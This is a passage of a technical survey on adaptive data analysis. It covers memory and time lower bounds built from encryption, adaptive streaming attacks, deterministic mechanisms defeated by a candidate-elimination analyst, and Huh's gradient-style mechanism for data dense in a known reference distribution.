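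The solution is for the analyst to wait until the mechanism has written its summary, and then pick a random hash function for each point that shrinks the point's λ-bit key to λ/10 bits. The analyst encrypts the marks under these short keys. The queries include the hash functions, so anyone with a full key can compute the short one and decrypt. But the mechanism couldn't have stored the short keys in advance, and partial information about a full key usually leaves the short one almost perfectly random. Dinur and colleagues proved that a summary of s bits compromises at most 2s/λ + 4 keys, however the mechanism wrote it. The other short keys look random even to someone who has the summary, the hash functions and all the compromised short keys.

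For n = 10,000 there are 20 million data points. With λ = 1,280, the short keys have 128 bits, the full list of keys fills 3.2 gigabytes, and 10,000 keys fill 1.6 megabytes. A summary of 0.8 megabytes then lets the mechanism decrypt the marks of only about 10,000 points, and the analyst can proceed with Steinke and Ullman's attack. The attack works even if the mechanism chooses what to store and these points are not a random sample, because a fingerprinting code works against any group of pirates of the right size.

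The proof requires encryption that resists non-uniform attackers, who may receive fixed advice for each key length, even advice that would take too long to compute. This assumption is standard, though somewhat stronger than security against ordinary efficient attackers. If the encryption also resists attackers whose running time is exponential in some small power of the key length, λ only has to grow like a power of log k.

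### Is sample size really memory?

Dinur and colleagues conclude that the earlier lower bounds come from a limit on memory rather than on the number of samples. The theorem supports this in the sense that a hospital's worst-case guarantee would hardly improve if it collected a hundred times as many records but had to condense them to the same size before opening them to queries.

The conclusion depends on the rule that access to the data ends before the first query. A mechanism that could draw new data while answering queries would need very little memory, because it could answer each one from a fresh batch and then discard the batch.

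The limit on memory here also replaces only the limit on sample size, so the limit on computing time is still needed. With unlimited time, a mechanism could store n random points and run private multiplicative weights on them, and it would then be able to answer far more than n² queries when the keys are short.

The full description of the distribution in the proof is only a constant factor longer than the summaries that fail, and a mechanism that could store all of it could answer any number of queries. Dinur and colleagues consider this a strength of the theorem, because the hardness doesn't come from an enormously complicated population. But the constant is large. In the example it is 4,000, since 0.8 megabytes is not enough and 3.2 gigabytes is.

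### The memory cost of privacy

The same encryption also makes it possible to determine whether differential privacy requires more memory. Suppose a dataset consists of n keys, and a query contains one ciphertext per key, each hiding a list of m bits. The algorithm must condense the keys into a summary before it receives the query, then estimate the average of the hidden lists to within 0.1 in every position.

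Storing about log m randomly chosen keys is enough without privacy, and about √m are enough with it. Dinur and colleagues proved that an efficient private algorithm needs nearly that much memory, even if the dataset is far larger than necessary. With s bits of memory, the algorithm can decrypt only about 2s/λ of the lists. If the lists are the codewords of a fingerprinting code, and there are few enough of them for its length m, accurate averages violate privacy, as in the argument of Bun and colleagues. The memory must therefore be at least of order λ·√(m/log n). Ignoring constants, and logarithmic factors in the private case, lists of a million bits require about 1,000 keys with privacy, while 20 are enough without it.

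Dinur and colleagues admit that this problem is somewhat unnatural. In *Keeping a Secret Requires a Good Memory*, Epasto, Lyu and Manurangsi (2026) found, without any cryptographic assumption, an exponential gap between the memory needed with and without privacy for a natural estimation task. They studied user-level privacy, which protects everything a person contributes, not just one record. A private algorithm then has to keep track of people who contribute too much. They proved that this takes memory proportional to the number of such people, while constant memory is enough without privacy.

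### Streams that react to the answers

A streaming algorithm reads a sequence of data that is too long to store, such as the traffic through a router, and keeps a running estimate of some quantity. The classical analyses assume that the stream doesn't depend on the algorithm's earlier outputs. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes a simple attack that violates this assumption. An algorithm keeps a random sample of a stream of numbers between 0 and 1, and an adversary can see which numbers it keeps. The adversary first sends 0.5. If the algorithm keeps a number, the adversary sends only larger numbers from then on, and if not, only smaller ones. Each new number is the midpoint of the remaining range. Every number in the sample is then smaller than every number outside it, so the sample's median is useless as an estimate of the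 stream's median.

Other streaming algorithms can withstand adaptive inputs with little extra memory, and by 2020 it seemed possible that every streaming problem had such an algorithm. *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2021) disproved this by turning adaptive data analysis into a streaming problem. The first n items of the stream are the sample, each a data point with its secret key. Each later block of items encodes one encrypted query, and at the end of the block the algorithm has to estimate the query's average over the sample.

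If the stream is fixed in advance, the algorithm can keep a few random data points with their keys and use them for every query. This takes about (log w)² bits of memory, where w is a parameter that sets the size of the problem. Against an adaptive adversary, every algorithm needs at least w bits. For w = 1,000,000, the stream has about 10^30 items. Ignoring constants, the algorithm then needs about 400 bits if the stream is fixed and at least a million if the adversary is adaptive.

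The streaming algorithm only has to describe the n items it received, so the proof has to connect this problem to accuracy on a distribution. Kaplan and colleagues do this with the counting argument for short transcripts. After reading the data points, an algorithm with w bits of memory is in one of at most 2^w states, and once its later coin tosses are fixed, that state determines the rest of the conversation. If the points are random draws from a distribution, the averages on the sample and on the distribution differ by at most about √(w/n). So if n is a large multiple of w, an algorithm that is accurate on its sample is also accurate on the distribution. But Steinke and Ullman's attack shows that a natural mechanism can't stay accurate on the distribution for n² queries.

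The remaining step is to force the algorithm to behave like a natural mechanism. Private-key encryption would do this only for efficient algorithms. One-time pads would do it for all algorithms, but they need about n² bits per data point, so storing even one point would take more than w bits.

Kaplan and colleagues instead used the bounded storage model, which the cryptographer Ueli Maurer introduced in 1992. Before each mark, the stream contains about w² public random bits. A short key of order log w bits determines which few of these bits to combine into a mask. An algorithm with the key can read those few bits as they pass, but one without it would have to store nearly all the random bits, which its memory can't hold. Unlimited computing time doesn't help, and neither would learning the key later, because the random bits have already passed. With about w² queries, w points per query and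 w² random bits per mark, the stream's length is of order w⁵.

This problem depends on the order of the items, unlike most classical streaming problems, such as counting the distinct items. Kaplan and colleagues also constructed a version in which order doesn't matter, but it again required private-key encryption, so its lower bound applies only to efficient algorithms. They left open whether an order-independent version without this restriction exists.

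### Boxes that take time to open

In *Dynamic Algorithms Against an Adaptive Adversary*, Beimel, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) used adaptive data analysis to prove lower bounds on computing time. A dynamic algorithm keeps an answer up to date as its input changes. The answer might be, for example, the smallest number of links whose removal would split a network in two.

In their problem, the algorithm receives n closed boxes, each of which takes T steps to open. In each round it receives a function and must estimate the function's average over the contents of all the boxes. The contents are the sample, and the functions are the queries. The opening time replaces the secret key, because an unopened box is like a data point whose key the algorithm lacks.

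If the functions are fixed in advance, the algorithm can open a few random boxes at the start and use their contents throughout. Against an adaptive adversary, it needs as much time as it would take to open a constant fraction of all n boxes. For T = n⁶ and about n² rounds, the total time rises from about n⁶ to n⁷.

To see why, suppose the algorithm opens only one box in 2,000, and the contents are random draws from the distribution in Steinke and Ullman's attack. After about n² queries, some answer must be far from the query's true average over the distribution. The algorithm's answers are close to the averages over the boxes, so this query's average over the boxes must also be far from its true average. But the queries depend only on the boxes that the algorithm opened. The unopened boxes are still fresh draws, so by Hoeffding's inequality the two averages must be close, which is a contradiction.

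The result assumes one-way functions, because the boxes still contain the secret keys of the original attack. It also assumes that suitable boxes exist. Beimel and colleagues could construct them only from a random oracle, an idealized random function that everyone can consult. They apply the function T times in a row to a random starting value and mask the contents with the result. In practice, a cryptographic hash function would replace the oracle, but no one has proved that this is safe.

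Differential privacy provides a matching algorithm. To handle r updates, it runs about √r independent copies of an algorithm designed for fixed inputs. For each answer, it queries a few random copies and publishes a private estimate of the median of their outputs. Privacy here protects the copies' random choices instead of anyone's data, so an adversary can't learn enough about those choices to make most copies fail. In the box problem, n² rounds require about n copies, which again gives a total of n·T. With some refinements, the same method let Beimel and colleagues use about n^(3/4) steps to update the estimate for splitting a network of n nodes. Earlier methods that were safe against adaptive inputs had to reprocess all the links.

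### Where streaming stands in 2026

The memory a streaming algorithm needs against an adaptive adversary depends heavily on whether the stream can remove items as well as add them. If it can only add items, many quantities can double only about log N times, where N is the number of possible items. Woodruff and Zhou describe methods that use this limit and need little more memory than ordinary algorithms. Their guarantees hold against adversaries with unlimited computing power.

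Removals give the adversary many more chances. In the 1990s, Noga Alon, Yossi Matias and Mario Szegedy devised a method for estimating the sum of the squares of the items' counts. In its simplest form, it gives each item a random sign, +1 or −1, and keeps a single counter. It adds an item's sign to the counter when the item arrives and subtracts the sign when the item leaves. The estimate is the square of the counter, which is correct on average. But as in the voting example, an adversary who sees the estimate can learn the signs and make them add up. The adversary adds new items one at a time and removes each one that lowers the estimate. After 1,000 items, about 500 remain, all with the same sign. The estimate is then about 250,000, while the true sum is about 500.

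Adding more counters doesn't solve the problem. This method is a linear sketch, which stores only fixed weighted sums of the counts. Woodruff and Zhou report that for several standard quantities, every linear sketch needs memory of at least some fixed power of N to withstand adaptive inputs with removals. This lower bound applies only to linear sketches, regardless of their running time. For the sum of squares, they also give an algorithm that handles removals against adaptive adversaries with memory polynomial in log N and in the inverse of the permitted relative error.

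The adversary's computing power matters in the white-box model, where the adversary can see the algorithm's memory and all its random choices. If that power is unlimited, estimating the sum of squares generally takes memory proportional to N. If the adversary is efficient, some tasks need much less memory, such as recovering a list of counts that are nearly all zero. The algorithms for these tasks rely on the Short Integer Solution problem, the problem of finding small whole-number coefficients, not all zero, that make a combination of given random vectors equal zero modulo some number. If this problem is hard, an efficient adversary can't find two different lists of counts that produce the same sketch, even though such lists can exist and the adversary can see the sketch's weights.

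## 2026: deterministic mechanisms, where the analyst's computing power decides

An efficient adversary can fail where an unbounded one succeeds in the white-box streaming model, and also in adaptive data analysis when the mechanism is deterministic, meaning that its answers depend only on the sample and the queries. The general methods for answering n² queries all rely on random noise or random subsamples. Cohen and colleagues proved that a deterministic mechanism can match these methods against efficient analysts by using a pseudorandom generator. But an unbounded analyst can defeat it after about n·log n queries if the domain is large enough.

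### Random bits from the order of the data

Researchers knew the positive result informally for years before Cohen and colleagues wrote out a proof. A deterministic mechanism can get random bits from the sample, because independent data points arrive in random order. Nissim and colleagues had already used this order as an encryption key.

1. Take the first half of the sample and cut it into blocks. With a million data points, this gives 707 blocks of 707 points.
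2. In each block, compare the first half with the second half, like two words in a dictionary. Write down a 1 if the first half comes earlier and a 0 if it comes later.
3. Use the resulting string of bits as the seed of a pseudorandom generator.
4. Run the Gaussian method on the second half of the sample, with the generator's output in place of random bits.

Suppose a block contains four people aged 31, 54, 31 and 47. Its halves, (31, 54) and (31, 47), have the same first age, and 54 is greater than 47, so the bit is 0. The order 31, 47, 31, 54 was equally likely and would have given a 1. Swapping the halves of one block doesn't affect the other blocks, so the bits are independent and fair, whatever the distribution. They are also independent of the second half of the sample, so the noise is independent of the points it protects.

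The Gaussian method needs on the order of n² random bits for n² queries, up to logarithmic factors. The generator stretches the 707 bits to that length.

### Samples that are nearly all alike

The extraction fails if the two halves of a block are identical. If every record in the population is the same, this happens in every block and the sample contains no randomness, but such a population is also very easy to describe.

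The mechanism therefore first counts how often the most common record occurs. If that record makes up at least 95% of the points, the mechanism extracts nothing and answers every query with the query's value at that record. With high probability, the record then makes up at least 90% of the population. The other records together can change a true average by at most 0.1, so the answers are accurate for any number of queries.

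The proof of the step from 95% to 90% can't check every possible record separately, because the domain may be enormous. Suppose instead that no record has a probability of 90% or more. Then the records can be split into two groups, neither with more than 90% of the probability. If one record made up 95% of the sample, its group would make up at least 95%, which Hoeffding's inequality makes extremely unlikely.

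If the most common record makes up less than 95%, two random points from the sample agree with probability at most about 90.5%. A tie requires 353 such agreements in a row, so the chance of a tie in any of the 707 blocks is below one in a trillion.

### Why the generator is good enough

If an efficient analyst could defeat this mechanism but not the same mechanism with truly random bits, someone could use that analyst to test whether a string is random.

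1. Draw a fresh sample from the distribution, and a small separate set of points for checking answers.
2. Let the analyst question the Gaussian method on the fresh sample, with the string as the source of its noise.
3. If any answer is clearly too far from the average over the separate set, guess that the string came from the generator.

The queries don't depend on the separate set, so a number of points proportional to log n is enough to check them all. The test runs in polynomial time because the analyst does, and it would distinguish the generator's output from a random string, which no polynomial-time test can do if the generator is secure.

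The first step assumes that one can draw points from the distribution efficiently, which may not be true. Cohen and colleagues avoid this assumption by fixing an especially useful sample and checking set in advance and building them into the test. Like the encryption of Dinur and colleagues, the generator must therefore resist non-uniform attackers. With such a generator, the deterministic mechanism answers n² queries from any efficient analyst, up to logarithmic factors.

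An unbounded analyst could find the seed by asking queries whose value is 1/2 at every point. The sample average is then exactly 1/2, so each answer reveals the noise. If each answer reveals ten bits of the generator's output, about 75 answers would usually rule out all but one of the 2^707 seeds. The analyst could then subtract the noise from all later answers, leaving the plain sample average, which the voting analyst defeats. An efficient analyst would see the same noise but couldn't use it to predict the next noise value.

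### Crossing out samples

A different deterministic mechanism might not have this weakness, so Cohen and colleagues constructed an attack that works against any deterministic mechanism. They began with natural mechanisms, which receive only the query's values at the points in their sample.

An analyst with unlimited computing power who knows the mechanism's algorithm can compute what it would answer for every possible sample. After each real answer, the analyst rules out every sample that would have produced a different one. The analyst aims to find queries that eliminate a large share of the remaining samples whatever the answer is.

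Take a domain of eight points, numbered 1 to 8, with a uniform distribution. The mechanism holds two different points and reports plain sample averages, so there are 28 possible samples. The analyst considers threshold queries, which are 1 on the points up to some number j and 0 on the rest. As j goes from 0 to 8, the number of candidates with an answer above 0.5 is

0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28.

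These numbers can't jump from 0 to 28 in one step. Moving the threshold from 5 to 6, for example, changes the query only at point 6, which only seven of the 28 candidate samples contain. The answers for the other 21 stay the same. So at some threshold, the answer must be above 0.5 for some candidates but not for others. At j = 6, the split is 15 to 13.

If the real sample consists of points 5 and 7, the attack can go like this:

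| Points where the query is 1 | Answer | True average | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 12 |
| 1 to 7 | 1 | 0.875 | 6 |
| 1 to 3, and 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 to 4, and 7 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 2 |
| 1 to 5, and 7 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

After the second query, every remaining candidate contains point 7, so the analyst sets every later query to 1 on that point and moves the threshold through the other points. All five answers are within 0.25 of the truth. The analyst then asks a query that is 1 only on points 5 and 7. The mechanism answers 1, but the true average is 0.25.

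Rounding doesn't prevent this. Suppose a mechanism has 10,000 points out of 200,000 and rounds its averages to the nearest multiple of 0.1. If the true average is 0.5, nearly all candidate samples have averages between 0.48 and 0.52, which round to 0.5, so the analyst learns almost nothing. But if the analyst moves the threshold so that the true average is 0.45, about half of the candidates' averages round to 0.4 and the rest to 0.5.

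Noise that the mechanism computes from its sample by a complicated rule is even worse, because the analyst can compute that noise for each candidate sample. An answer such as 0.4731 might then match only a few candidates.

### The argument for every natural mechanism

The general proof uses a uniform distribution over N = 20n points and a tolerance of 0.1. A point is common if at least 80% of the current candidates contain it. Each candidate has at most n different points, so there are at most n/0.8 = 1.25n common points.

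The analyst considers a series of queries, starting with one that is 1 on the common points and 0 elsewhere. Each later query is 1 on one more point, until the last is 1 everywhere. The true average of the first query is at most 1.25n/20n, or about 0.06, so any accurate answer is below 0.2. Any accurate answer to the last query is at least 0.9. If at least 10% of the candidates would give an inaccurate answer to either of these two queries, the analyst asks that query. Then either the mechanism makes an error or the analyst can cross out at least 10% of the candidates.

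Otherwise, most candidates answer below 0.5 at the start and above 0.5 at the end. There must be two neighbouring queries, q and q′, such that most candidates answer at most 0.5 to q but above 0.5 to q′. One of these two always eliminates at least 10% of the candidates:

- If no single answer to q fits more than 90% of the candidates, the analyst asks q.
- Otherwise, more than 90% give the same answer to q, and that answer is at most 0.5. The point that q′ adds isn't common, so fewer than 80% of the candidates contain it. More than 10% of all candidates therefore give the shared answer to q and don't contain the new point, which means that they give the same answer to q′. If the analyst asks q′ and the answer is above 0.5, it can cross out these candidates. If the answer is at most 0.5, it can cross out more than half.

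When only one candidate is left, all its points are common. The first query equals 1 on the sample points and nowhere else, and its true average is at most 0.05, while the last query has a true average of 1. A natural mechanism receives n ones for either query and gives the same answer, so it must be wrong on at least one. Hardt and Ullman's analyst had to toss a coin at this stage, but here the analyst can compute which query the mechanism will get wrong.

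There are N^n possible samples at the start, and each query leaves at most 90% of them. The attack therefore ends after at most about

n·ln(20n)/ln(10/9) ≈ 9.5·n·ln(20n)

queries. For n = 10,000 that is 1.2 million, compared with n² = 100 million. If every query eliminated half of the candidates, it would take 176,000. The rounded sample average is deterministic and stays accurate for a number of queries proportional to n, so the limit for natural deterministic mechanisms is known up to a factor of log n.

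This attack needs no secret knowledge of the distribution, but going through every possible sample would take enormous computing power, since there are about 10^330 of them even for n = 100. A random selection of candidates is enough, because the analyst only has to estimate what share of all candidates would give each answer. If P equalled NP, an efficient analyst could make such a selection for any efficient mechanism, by a 1986 result on random generation by Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani. The mechanism that takes its seed from the sample is natural, so its n² guarantee can't hold unless P ≠ NP and must therefore rest on some computational assumption.

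### Mechanisms that read the whole query

Earlier attacks handled mechanisms that aren't natural by encrypting the query's values, but that is not enough here. The halving argument works only if each candidate gives the same answer to two particular queries, and encryption guarantees only that the answers don't depend on hidden values on average over the random keys. Moving the threshold by one point changes one ciphertext, and a mechanism could compute its noise from the whole list of ciphertexts, so all candidates might change their answers, including those that don't contain the point.

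Cohen and colleagues solved this by hiding the data points themselves. The domain is a table with N rows and M columns, where M is huge. In each row, one randomly chosen cell is a real data point, and the distribution is uniform over these N cells. The analyst knows where all the real cells are, but the mechanism receives only those in its sample. For each query, the analyst writes the threshold pattern into the real cells and fills all other cells with random bits.

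To move the threshold past a point, the analyst has to change the real cell in that row from 0 to 1. The analyst may also change the filler bits in the row, as long as each table on its own still has random filler. Suppose the mechanism's noise depends on whether the number of 1s in each row is odd or even. Changing only the real cell would change the noise, but if the analyst also flips one filler cell, the noise stays the same.

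The mechanism may depend on the row in any other way, so the proof covers all possible samples without a point in this row. Recording whether the mechanism would answer below 0.5 on each of these samples gives a list of at most N^n bits. If the row has far more than N^n cells, most cells can barely influence this list. Cohen and colleagues proved that a random cell changes the distribution of the list by at most √(2N^n/M), measured by the largest difference in the probability of any event.

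Suppose, for example, that the list is a single bit, the majority of a million cells. Fixing one cell as 1 instead of 0 changes the probability of a majority of 1s by about 0.0008, and the bound for a one-bit list is 0.0014. Because the influence is so small, the analyst can draw the two tables jointly, using what is called a coupling, so that the whole list nearly always stays the same. The answers for candidates without the changed point then stay on the same side of 0.5, and the halving argument still works.

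Later rounds are harder, because earlier tables reveal information about the real cells. Cohen and colleagues bound this leak by comparing the analyst's tables with completely random ones. In each round, any particular table is at most (N + 1)·2^N times as likely to come from the analyst as from random filling. Over k rounds, these factors multiply, and the failure probability from the first round can grow by up to their product. A sufficiently large M compensates for this growth, which is why the domain needs 2^O(n² log n) points. The mechanism then makes an error with probability at least 199/200.

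Cohen and colleagues obtained this general proof with ChatGPT, then edited and verified it. In their abstract, they state the result for the random oracle model, in which both players can consult a public random string, but the proof doesn't use an oracle.

For n = 1,000, the proof's settings require a domain in which each data point takes about 3.8 billion bits, or 470 megabytes. A query has a random bit for each of roughly 2^(3.8 billion) columns in every row, so nobody could write one down. The theorem shows what unlimited computing power could do in principle, but it doesn't threaten any mechanism that anyone would use.

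### How many random bits a mechanism needs

The halving attack fails against Gaussian noise generated from truly random bits, because each candidate could have produced any answer, given the right noise. The n² guarantee of Bassily and colleagues covers every adaptive analyst, including those with unlimited computing power.

Cohen and colleagues also considered mechanisms with a limited number b of random bits. The analyst now keeps a list of candidate pairs, each a sample and a string of b bits. The list starts with 2^b·N^n pairs, so eliminating them takes on the order of n·log n + b queries. The number of queries a mechanism can answer therefore grows at most in proportion to b once b exceeds n·log n.

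Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the limits on the very large domains of this attack are:

| Mechanism | Efficient analyst | Unbounded analyst |
|---|---|---|
| No random bits | n² | n |
| b random bits, with b below n² | n² | n + b |
| Unlimited random bits | n² | n² |

The first two entries for efficient analysts assume that pseudorandom generators exist.

The middle row can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors, because the subsampling method that Blanc analyzed needs only a modest number of random bits per query to pick its sample points. With 100 million data points and α = 0.1, for instance, the formula n²α⁴ gives 10^12 queries. Each query uses about 100 points, and choosing each point takes about 27 bits, so the total is about 2.7·10^15 bits. The halving attack shows that at least 1.5·10^11 bits are necessary.

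Ordinary software typically produces its noise with a pseudorandom generator from a seed of a few hundred bits. In theory, such a program belongs in the middle row with a very small b, so its guarantee beyond about n queries depends on the analyst having limited computing power.

The need for so many random bits comes from adaptivity. Ghentiyala, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed in *Overcoming the Randomness-Utility Trade-off in Answering Differentially Private Linear Queries* that when the analyst submits all k queries at once, a differentially private mechanism can answer them with only about log k random bits on average, and with an error as small as this form of privacy allows. Their mechanism divides the space of possible answer lists into cells and picks one at random, with much higher probability for cells close to the true list. Only a polynomial number of cells are likely to be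 picked, so a few bits are enough to choose one.

They were motivated by the number of random bits that differential privacy needs in practice. By one estimate, the US Census needed 7.2·10^14. But their result doesn't help against the halving attack, because it covers queries submitted all at once, while the attack uses earlier answers to choose later queries. For queries fixed in advance, plain sample averages describe the population well without any randomness, so the random bits are only for privacy.

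### Why the attack needs to know its target

Steinke and Ullman's analyst runs the same algorithm against every mechanism, but the halving analyst has to simulate the particular mechanism it faces. Cohen and colleagues show that this is unavoidable. Fixing all of a randomized mechanism's coin tosses in advance makes it deterministic, so a single analyst that could defeat every deterministic mechanism after about n queries would also defeat the Gaussian method, whatever its coin tosses were. That is impossible, because the Gaussian method withstands about n² queries from every analyst.

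Keeping the algorithm secret would therefore help only as much as random bits do. If the designer picks one of 2^b algorithms at random, the analyst can treat the choice as b unknown bits and needs only about b more queries.

### Small domains

A small domain can protect a deterministic mechanism that evaluates queries outside its sample, such as the noise-free Median Mechanism of Dwork and colleagues. It doesn't protect a natural mechanism, because the attack on those needs only 20n possible points. The Median Mechanism's medians depend only on the queries and the earlier answers, so they are the same for all candidate samples that fit the conversation so far. A candidate gives a different answer only where it would have triggered a correction, which is rare when the domain is small. The candidates' answers can therefore move together when the threshold moves, so an answer may eliminate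 hardly any of them.

Still, this protection takes a lot of data. For 100-bit records, a tolerance of 0.1 and a million queries, the theorem of Dwork and colleagues requires about 14 billion data points for the Median Mechanism. Splitting the sample, which is also deterministic, needs only about one billion. The Median Mechanism needs less data than splitting when there are many more queries. For 10^12 queries, it needs about 50 billion points, while splitting needs more than 10^15.

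The guarantees for the noise-free methods require n to be larger than the dimension d, and the general attack requires d to be of order n²·log n. When d falls between these two ranges, neither result determines how many queries a deterministic mechanism can answer from an unbounded analyst.

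## 2026: efficient mechanisms for data close to a known distribution

The attacks on efficient mechanisms scatter 2000n data points over an enormous domain, and the mechanism can learn their locations only from its sample. People with real data often know more beforehand. They may know roughly what the records will look like, even if not the answers they are after. Huh showed how an efficient mechanism can use such knowledge to answer far more than n² queries. The guarantee holds against every analyst, including one who knows the true distribution and has unlimited computing power.

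### Dense distributions

The mechanism starts with a reference distribution G, in the form of an efficient program that draws random points from it. The true distribution D is λ-dense in G if

D(x) ≤ G(x)/λ for every point x,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. For λ = 1 the two distributions are the same. For λ = 1/2 no point is more than twice as likely under D as under G.

Dense distributions can arise when an unknown filter is applied to a known distribution. Suppose a statistics office can generate realistic records of a country's residents, but its sample comes only from people who answered a survey. If at least half of all residents would answer, the distribution of respondents is 1/2-dense regardless of why people answer or refuse, because leaving out up to half of a population can at most double the share of anyone who remains.

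Unknown labels have the same effect. Suppose a hospital has an archive of ten million scans and pays radiologists to check a random sample of them for a certain disease. The hospital knows the distribution of the scans but not of the diagnoses. For its reference distribution, it picks a random scan from the archive and tosses a fair coin for the diagnosis. Under this reference, each scan with its correct diagnosis has exactly half its true probability, so the true distribution is 1/2-dense, however complicated the relation between scans and diagnoses is.

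An old dataset may be unsuitable as a reference. A record missing from it has probability zero under G, so if that record can occur in the new data, D isn't dense in G for any λ.

### Guessing from earlier queries

Queries in this method take the values −1 and +1, so a yes/no question with equally many yeses and noes averages 0, and an error of 0.1 in the average is an error of five percentage points in the share of yeses. The mechanism keeps a list of some earlier queries, each with a plus or minus sign, and works as follows.

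1. When a query q arrives, the mechanism draws random points from the reference. For each listed query u, it estimates the average of q(x)·u(x). This is 1 if the two queries always agree, 0 if they agree half the time, and −1 if they never agree.
2. It adds up these averages with their signs and multiplies the total by α/16. The result is its guess, which is 0 as long as the list is empty.
3. It compares the guess with the query's sample average. If they differ by at most α/2, it answers with the guess.
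4. Otherwise it answers with the sample average, rounded to a multiple of α/2. It also adds q to the list, with a plus if the guess was too low and a minus if it was too high.
5. If the list ever exceeds a preset length, the mechanism stops adding to it and answers with its guesses.

This method stores only the list, and each correction is a small step of gradient descent. Unlike private multiplicative weights, it never has to go through the whole domain.

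Take α = 0.1, and suppose the first query tests whether classifier A gives the right diagnosis. On the sample it is right 70% of the time, an average of 0.4. The guess is 0, so the mechanism answers 0.4 and adds the query to its list. Each addition moves the guess for that query by only 0.1/16 = 0.00625. If the analyst keeps repeating the query, the guess reaches 0.35 after 56 additions, which is close enough. The list also affects the guess for a classifier B that agrees with A on 80% of the scans. The product of the two queries has an average of 0.6, so the guess for B is 0.6·0.35 = 0.21.

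The voting analyst fails against this mechanism. With 10,000 data points, the sample averages for 5,000 worthless attributes scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The mechanism would use the sample for its answer only if one of these averages differed from 0 by more than 0.05, or five standard deviations. With a probability above 99%, it answers 0 every time, so the analyst learns none of the signs and can't use them to construct a vote that fits the noise.

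### Why the list stays short

The number of additions has a limit that depends only on α and λ. To see this, let w(x) = D(x)/G(x), and let v(x) be α/16 times the signed sum of the listed queries at x. The true answer to a query q is then the average of q·w over the reference, and the guess is the average of q·v. Their distance is

Φ = E_G[ (w − v)² ],

where E_G means the average over G. At the start v is 0, so Φ is the average of w². Since w is at most 1/λ and has an average of 1, Φ is at most 1/λ.

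Suppose the guess is too low by an amount g. Adding (α/16)·q to v changes Φ by −2·(α/16)·g + (α/16)², because q² is always 1. The mechanism makes this change only if its estimated guess and the sample average differ by more than α/2. If both are accurate to within α/8, g is more than α/4, and Φ falls by at least

2·(α/16)·(α/4) − (α/16)² = 7α²/256.

The calculation is the same when the guess is too high. Because Φ can't go below 0, there are at most 256/(7λα²), or about 37/(λα²), additions. Huh sets a looser limit of 128/(λα²). For α = 0.1 and λ = 1/2, Huh's limit is 25,600, regardless of the number of queries or the dimension of the data. The corresponding limit for private multiplicative weights grows with the dimension, because that mechanism starts from uniform weights on the whole domain.

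The proof uses only the average of w², so a few points may be much more common in the data than the density condition allows. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of the reference population but 3% of the data, and the two otherwise agree. The density λ is then only 1/30, but the average of w² is 1.84, so the mechanism needs no more data than for λ = 1/2.

### From a short list to a small sample

As with the noise-free Median Mechanism, someone who knows the analyst's strategy can replay the conversation from a record of the corrections. The points that the mechanism draws from the reference don't depend on the sample, so the proof can fix them in advance. Each entry in the record consists of the number of the round, a rounded answer and a sign. With at most K corrections there are at most (24k/α)^K possible records, and Hoeffding's inequality has to cover k queries for each. This requires a sample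 of order K·log(k/α)/α². As K is of order 1/(λα²), the result is

n ≈ log(k/α)/(λα⁴),

plus a term of order 1/α² times the logarithm of the inverse failure probability.

The number of data points needed must grow with log k, even for dense data and queries fixed in advance. Huh considers records of k bits, all fair coins except one with a slight bias. Any mechanism that answers accurately for every bit reveals which one is biased, and identifying that bit requires on the order of (log k)/α² points. The dependence on α is not settled, because the upper bound has α⁴ in its denominator and the lower bound has only α², a gap of a factor of 100 at α = 0.1.

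The table compares the formula with the Gaussian method's, √k/α², for α = 0.1 and λ = 1/2. It omits constants and the Gaussian method's remaining logarithmic factors.

| Queries | Data points for the Gaussian method | Data points for Huh's mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 230,000 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 322,000 |
| 14 million | 374,000 | 375,000 |
| 1 billion | 3.2 million | 461,000 |
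| 1 trillion | 100 million | 599,000 |

The new mechanism needs less data once the number of queries is somewhat above ten million. At α = 0.01 the crossing point rises to about 400 billion, because of the fourth power of α. People rarely make that many queries, but a training program can. Gradient descent on a model with a million parameters needs a million averages at every step, so a thousand steps take a billion queries. These queries can take values between −1 and 1, not just −1 or +1, so Huh replaces each with many yes/no queries that compare its value with random thresholds. In this example, about 21,000 yes/no queries are enough to replace each original query, and this raises the formula's sample size only from 461,000 to about 660,000.

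The constants in the proof are large. For ten million yes/no queries at α = 0.1 and λ = 1/2, with a 1% chance of failure, the proof requires about 7 billion data points. That is still fewer than the roughly 43 billion that splitting the sample would need for the same guarantee.

An efficient mechanism can still be slow. The published procedure draws about 10^20 reference points per query in this example, because the number of draws grows with k². Since the list is short, several billion draws would be enough, by Hoeffding's inequality applied to the whole signed sum.

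### Why encrypted queries still defeat efficient mechanisms

The result is consistent with the cryptographic limit of n² queries, because the data in that attack are not dense in any reference that an efficient mechanism has. Steinke and Ullman's distribution is uniform over 2000n pairs, each a number and its secret key. A mechanism given only this format can use random numbers with random keys as its reference. If the keys have 128 bits, each real pair is 2^128 times as likely under the true distribution as under the reference. The density is then 2^(−128), and the formula requires more than 10^38 data points.

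No other reference distribution G helps unless it reveals the keys. If the data distribution is 1/2-dense in G, every real pair has a probability of at least 1/(4000n) under G. For n = 10,000, a program that samples from G would produce each pair at least once per 40 million draws on average. After a billion draws, the mechanism would almost certainly have all 20 million keys.

The limit for deterministic mechanisms doesn't apply to dense data either. Cohen and colleagues hide 20n real points in a vast table, so their data are not dense. Huh's mechanism uses randomness only to estimate averages over the reference. With unlimited time, it could compute those averages exactly, which would make it deterministic, and it could still answer exponentially many queries from any analyst, provided the data are dense.

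### When limited queries make data look dense

The proof uses the true distribution D only through the averages of the analyst's queries. The guarantee therefore holds even if D is not dense, as long as some dense distribution D′ has the same average, to within α/16, for every query the analyst might ask. Huh calls such a D pseudodense. The mechanism doesn't need to know D′.

The outputs of a pseudorandom generator are an extreme example. They are such a tiny share of all strings of their length that the uniform distribution on them is far from dense in the uniform distribution on all strings. But an efficient analyst's queries have nearly the same average under both distributions.

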